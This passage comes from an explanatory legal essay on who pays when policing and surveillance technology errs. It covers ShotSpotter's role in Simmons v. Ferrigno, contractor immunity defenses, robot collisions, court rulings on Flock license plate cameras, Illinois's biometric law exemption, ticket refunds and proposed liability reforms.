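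A vendor that counts as a state actor may not get the qualified immunity that protects officers. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), the Supreme Court denied it to guards at a prison run for profit, reasoning that competition pushes such a firm not to be overly cautious. In *Filarsky v. Delia* (2012), the Court granted it to a private lawyer whom a California city had hired to help investigate a firefighter. Immunity therefore seems less likely for a large company working with little supervision, as the prison firm did, than for a consultant working alongside detectives, whose position is closer to the lawyer's.

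### Simmons v. Ferrigno

Silvon Simmons sued the vendor. On April 1, 2016, Joseph Ferrigno, a police officer in Rochester, New York, chased Simmons down a driveway and shot him three times. Ferrigno said Simmons had fired first, but Simmons said he had no gun and was running from a stranger who was pointing one at him. Police found a handgun nearby, but the DNA on it was not Simmons's.

ShotSpotter's software had classified the sounds as a helicopter. A company employee reclassified them as gunfire "per customer", meaning on the police department's word, and raised the number of shots from three to four. An officer then asked the company to check a longer recording for more shots. The employee found a fifth shot two seconds before the others, which fitted Ferrigno's account.

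Simmons stood trial for attempted aggravated murder in October 2017. The jury acquitted him of everything except possessing a gun. The trial judge later threw out that conviction after concluding that the jury should not have heard the recording or a ShotSpotter employee's testimony that the sounds were gunshots. Prosecutors admitted they could not prove the gun charge without that evidence, and the judge dismissed the case.

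Simmons sued the officers, the city, ShotSpotter and the employee who had testified. He accused the company of conspiring with police to invent the first shot. In September 2023 Judge Frank Geraci ruled for the company without a trial. The officer had never told the company how many shots he expected, and nothing in their messages suggested a plan to fabricate evidence. Two witnesses had heard only four shots, but Geraci held that this showed at most that ShotSpotter "was mistaken". He also dismissed the *Monell* claim, because Simmons had not proved that Rochester consistently failed to investigate or discipline its officers.

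A jury rejected all the claims against several officers in 2024. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict on June 23, 2025, according to *Simmons v. Ferrigno*, a summary by the legal research company Casemine. This time the jury heard the ShotSpotter recording, but the trial judge barred ShotSpotter's employee from saying that the sounds were gunshots.

Clark and Dooher described the technology as "court-tested and court-approved" in *Court to ShotSpotter Critics*. Clark, SoundThinking's chief executive, had personally approved the release of the Rochester recording in 2016. Their description is too strong, because the appeals court held only that the trial judge had acted within his discretion in letting the jury hear the recording, and its order sets no precedent.

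Simmons lost to the vendor because his claims required proof of deliberate wrongdoing. He did not accuse the company of negligence, so the court never decided whether a reviewer who carelessly mistakes another sound for a gunshot is liable to a person jailed as a result.

### Negligence and contractor defenses

A plaintiff who sues a vendor for negligence must prove that the vendor owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused an injury. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that the vendor is a state actor or meant any harm. The vendor will usually argue that it owed the plaintiff no duty because its contract is with the city, and that it didn't cause the injury because an officer decided how to respond to the alert. The argument about cause is weaker if officers did what the vendor expected. SoundThinking, for example, sells alerts to get police to the scene quickly,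 so it would struggle to argue that their arrival was unforeseeable.

Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. American courts have mostly applied this law to physical goods, so it suits a robot better than an alert from a human reviewer. In the European Union, a new directive counts software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It covers injuries, including medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property and data. Someone who spent a night in a cell because of a wrong match would need another legal basis for a claim unless the arrest also caused such an injury.

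Vendors may also argue that they share the government's protection. The leading cases all come from federal contracts:

| Supreme Court case | What the contractor did | When the defense works |
|---|---|---|
| *Yearsley* (1940) | Flooded a farm while building river dikes | The government lawfully authorized the work, and the contractor stayed within its instructions |
| *Boyle* (1988) | Made a military helicopter in which a pilot drowned | The government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the maker disclosed the dangers it knew of |
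| *Campbell-Ewald* (2016) | Arranged Navy recruiting texts to people who allegedly hadn't agreed to get them | It fails if the contractor breaks federal law and the government's explicit instructions |

The U.S. Supreme Court's *GEO Group v. Menocal*, decided in February 2026, made *Yearsley* less useful to contractors. GEO runs an immigration detention center in Colorado, where detainees had to clean common areas without pay and could do other work for $1 a day. They sued, and GEO claimed that it shared the government's immunity. The Court held that *Yearsley* provides a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit. A contractor that loses this argument before trial therefore has to wait until after the trial to appeal. Early appeals can delay a case for years.

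A city's vendor would need an equivalent defense under state law, and even then it would often struggle to meet these conditions. GEO lost in the trial court because it had developed the work rules itself. Likewise, SoundThinking chooses where to put its sensors in Sacramento and updates the software at its sole discretion, so it could not easily claim it was just following the city's orders. *Boyle* would be no easier to use, because a city that buys a standard product rarely approves detailed specifications.

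### Collisions with robots

In July 2016 a Knightscope K5 hit a 16-month-old boy at a shopping center in Palo Alto, California. His parents said the robot knocked him down, ran over his foot and kept going. Knightscope apologized but said the robot had swerved to avoid him and he had run backward into it. The boy had only minor injuries. In September 2024 a Starship delivery robot knocked down an employee at Arizona State University, who reported a cut arm and back pain, according to a campus police report.

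Such accidents fit ordinary negligence law much better than wrongful arrests do, because the injury is physical and the machine causes it directly, without an officer's decision in between. Several companies may still share the fault. The maker is responsible for sensors that can't detect a small child and for failing to warn customers of this. The operator may have skipped maintenance or ignored an alarm. The property owner may have sent the robot through a crowd, or kept using it after earlier collisions.

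Suppose a jury awards $100,000 and assigns 60% of the fault to the robot's maker, 25% to its operator and 15% to its owner. In some states, each defendant pays only its own share, so if the operator is bankrupt, the victim gets $75,000. In others, the victim can collect the full amount from any defendant, and the defendants then divide the cost among themselves. If the maker also operates the robot, as Knightscope often does, that company's share is 85%.

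A robot collision in a city park is more complicated because the city owns the property, and state immunity law may eliminate its share of the liability. The victim also has to meet the deadline for notifying the city of a claim. An indemnity can move the cost between the city and the vendor, but it doesn't enlarge the victim's claim. The victim's lawyers will need the robot's movement and sensor records to work out which company was at fault, so they should immediately ask the company holding those records to preserve them.

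### Lawsuits over the cameras themselves

Some people sue because they believe the surveillance itself is unlawful, even if it never leads to a stop. These cases largely avoid the *Monell* problem, because running the cameras is plainly the city's policy. But proving a violation is difficult. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get a person's cell phone location history, which can reveal all of their movements. Judges disagree about whether license plate readers reveal enough about a person's movements for the same rule to apply.

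| Ruling in 2026 | Type of case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Norfolk, Virginia, January | Two drivers sued the city | City won |
| Northern Oklahoma, October 1 | Defendant asked to exclude evidence | Judge excluded it |
| San Jose, California, October 2 | Lawsuit under the state constitution | Judge dismissed it |
| Alabama, November | Defendant asked to exclude evidence | Judge allowed it |

The most detailed of these rulings is *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia. Norfolk has 176 Flock cameras at 75 locations. In four and a half months, they photographed Lee Schmidt's car about 475 times and Crystal Arrington's about 325 times. Police had never searched for either car, but Judge Mark Davis held that the two drivers could challenge the collection and storage of the images.

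The plaintiffs lost on the main question. The cameras monitor a very small part of the city's roads, and on days when a car was seen more than once, the average gap between sightings was about 45 to 50 minutes. Judge Davis wrote that the answer in Norfolk was "not today", though he accepted that a larger system might become unconstitutional at some point.

Five months later the Supreme Court's *Chatrie* ruling extended *Carpenter*'s reasoning to Google's location data. In October Judge Sara Hill applied that reasoning to license plate readers in *United States v. Kyle*. A sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County had looked up Melisa Kyle's car because it had a California plate. The Flock search returned more than 50 sightings of the car in several states over a month. The deputy questioned Kyle about her travels, searched the car and found methamphetamine. Hill ruled that he had needed a warrant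 for the Flock search and excluded the drugs from the case. According to *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026), it was one of the first such rulings by a federal judge.

Norfolk's cameras record each plaintiff's plate two or three times a day and keep the data for 21 days, so a search for one plaintiff's car would return roughly 42 to 63 sightings, about as many as in Kyle's case but all in one city. The two judges therefore disagreed less about the amount of data than about its meaning. Davis focused on how much of a driver's day the cameras miss, while Hill objected that police could look back over anyone's past movements whenever it was convenient.

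In late November a federal judge in Alabama, Bill Lewis, rejected Hill's reasoning. He wrote that Flock provides only "a snapshot of the suspect's location" and that courts should not speculate about what the system may become (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras still* (2026) calls the San Jose dismissal much more typical than Hill's decision, because almost all challenges to plate readers have failed. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, reads the recent federal and state cases as a sign that the cameras are unconstitutional. It is too early to call these cases a trend, but the older rulings, though numerous, carry less weight because judges decided them before *Chatrie*.

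Appeals courts may soon settle some of this. The Norfolk drivers have appealed, with support from the privacy group EPIC (2026). An Ohio case, *United States v. Sturdivant*, is before the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, where the EFF and the ACLU are asking the judges to require a warrant (Crocker, 2026, *We’re Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*). The appeals court in Chicago is considering a case about Illinois's cameras (Bilyk, 2026, *Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license plate*). In Colorado, *Freeman v. Redfearn* will test whether the cameras are lawful under the state constitution.

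Even winning in court may bring an ordinary driver little redress. Excluding evidence helps a defendant such as Kyle, but does nothing for an innocent person whose movements an officer looked up. Schmidt and Arrington asked for an order against the cameras rather than damages. So far, drivers who object have had more success with councils than with judges. Tokson reports that more than 80 cities have canceled or declined to renew plate reader contracts.

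### The contractor exemption in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act gives people an unusually strong claim against companies. A private organization that collects a scan of someone's face without written consent owes that person $1,000 if it acted negligently, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. The person doesn't have to prove any further harm. A company that negligently scanned 10,000 people on a street could owe $10 million.

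But the act does not cover government bodies, and it exempts a contractor "when working for that State agency or local unit of government". Under the act, people can sue a bar that scans their faces as they walk past, but if a vendor does the same with the same camera under a city contract, they probably can't sue the vendor or the city.

The exemption has a reasonable purpose. Without it, a company that processed fingerprints for a police department might need written consent from every suspect. Its wording limits it to government work, so a vendor that reused the same face scans for a private customer should lose protection for that use. A council in Illinois could still protect residents by writing the act's main duties into the contract, along with a fixed payment for each violation and a clause that lets affected residents enforce the contract.

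### Refunds and other redress outside court

Lawsuits make little sense for small losses. New York City buses carry cameras from the company Hayden AI that record vehicles blocking bus lanes and stops, and the city issues the tickets. In late 2024, press reports revealed that about 3,800 of these tickets were wrong, many of them for legally parked cars. The system apparently had incorrect information about where parking was allowed. The authorities promised to cancel the tickets and refund drivers who had paid.

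Fines start at $50, so 3,800 tickets would add up to at least $190,000, but no driver would hire a lawyer to recover $50. Refunds worked because the city had a list of everyone affected, knew how much each had paid and could trace the tickets to one kind of mistake. The city should make such refunds automatic, since drivers who don't know about the error won't ask. The contract can then require the vendor to reimburse the city.

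This approach suits wrong tickets, towing fees and other losses with a clear price. It works less well for a wrongful stop, because police may not record that an alert caused it. A city could still offer a simple claims process in which it tells the person which system was involved, corrects the record, removes the face or plate from the watchlist and pays modest compensation. New York's comptroller can already settle claims against the city before they become lawsuits. Cities shouldn't require people to give up larger claims in return for a correction or an explanation.

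### Whether nobody is liable

The cases only partly support a common warning from critics of AI that everyone involved can blame someone else and nobody pays.

| Case | System | City and officers | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Williams, Chicago | Gunshot detection | City paid $500,000 with no finding of fault | Not sued |
| Robert Williams, Detroit | Face recognition | City paid and changed its rules | Not sued |
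| Silvon Simmons, Rochester | Gunshot detection | Jury rejected the claims against officers | Sued, and won before trial |

Two of the three men got money from a city, as did Denise Green and the family in Aurora. These are prominent cases, and people with weaker evidence or no lawyer may well have received nothing. But the vendor paid none of the three men, so taxpayers bore the cost in Chicago and Detroit unless a contract let the city recover some of it. The accountability gap is therefore mostly on the vendor's side, partly because plaintiffs' lawyers have good reasons to sue the city instead, since it made the arrest and can pay.

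### Three proposals

Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz propose in *AI Systems as State Actors* (2019) that courts treat some vendors as state actors when governments use their AI to make decisions about people. They argue that officials often can't explain such a system, so constitutional claims against the government alone may not involve anyone who understands what went wrong. If vendors were also liable, they would have a reason to build systems that respect people's rights.

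This would help with a service like ShotSpotter, where the company's own staff make important decisions. But it would not have saved Simmons's case, which failed for lack of evidence that anyone had fabricated the shot, not because the vendor was private. The Supreme Court has held that carelessness alone doesn't violate the right to due process, so most honest errors would still go uncompensated. Many courts also apply *Monell* to private companies, so a vendor would be liable only for its own policies, not for one reviewer's mistake.

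Strict liability would make vendors pay for harm their systems cause even if they took reasonable care. Victims would not have to find the faulty line of code or the careless reviewer. It suits robots because it is usually clear that a robot hit someone, and the company that profits from the robot can spread the cost across its customers.

Before a vendor could be made to pay for false alerts, however, someone would have to establish which alerts were false. For 82% of the ShotSpotter alerts in June 2023, New York's police could not tell whether there had been gunfire. A vendor that had to pay for every false alert might also withhold doubtful ones, including some for real shootings. If officers ignored an obvious mismatch, as Detroit's did in Woodruff's case, making the vendor pay all the compensation would leave the police with too little responsibility for the harm.

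Compulsory insurance would ensure that a small robot company or a nonprofit camera network could pay a judgment. Insurers might also demand tests and incident records before covering a system. But liability insurance pays only when the insured party is legally responsible, so it would have given Simmons nothing. Insurers have little data for pricing these risks, and policies often exclude deliberate acts. High premiums could also drive out small competitors and leave cities with even fewer vendors.

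Strict liability backed by compulsory insurance seems the best choice for robots and other machines that can physically injure people. For alerts and matches, a fault-based rule is fairer, but the court should presume that the vendor was at fault if it can't produce the recording, the match score and the record of who reviewed it. A careful company could meet that requirement cheaply, and a person in Simmons's position would no longer have to prove what happened inside a system that only the vendor can see.
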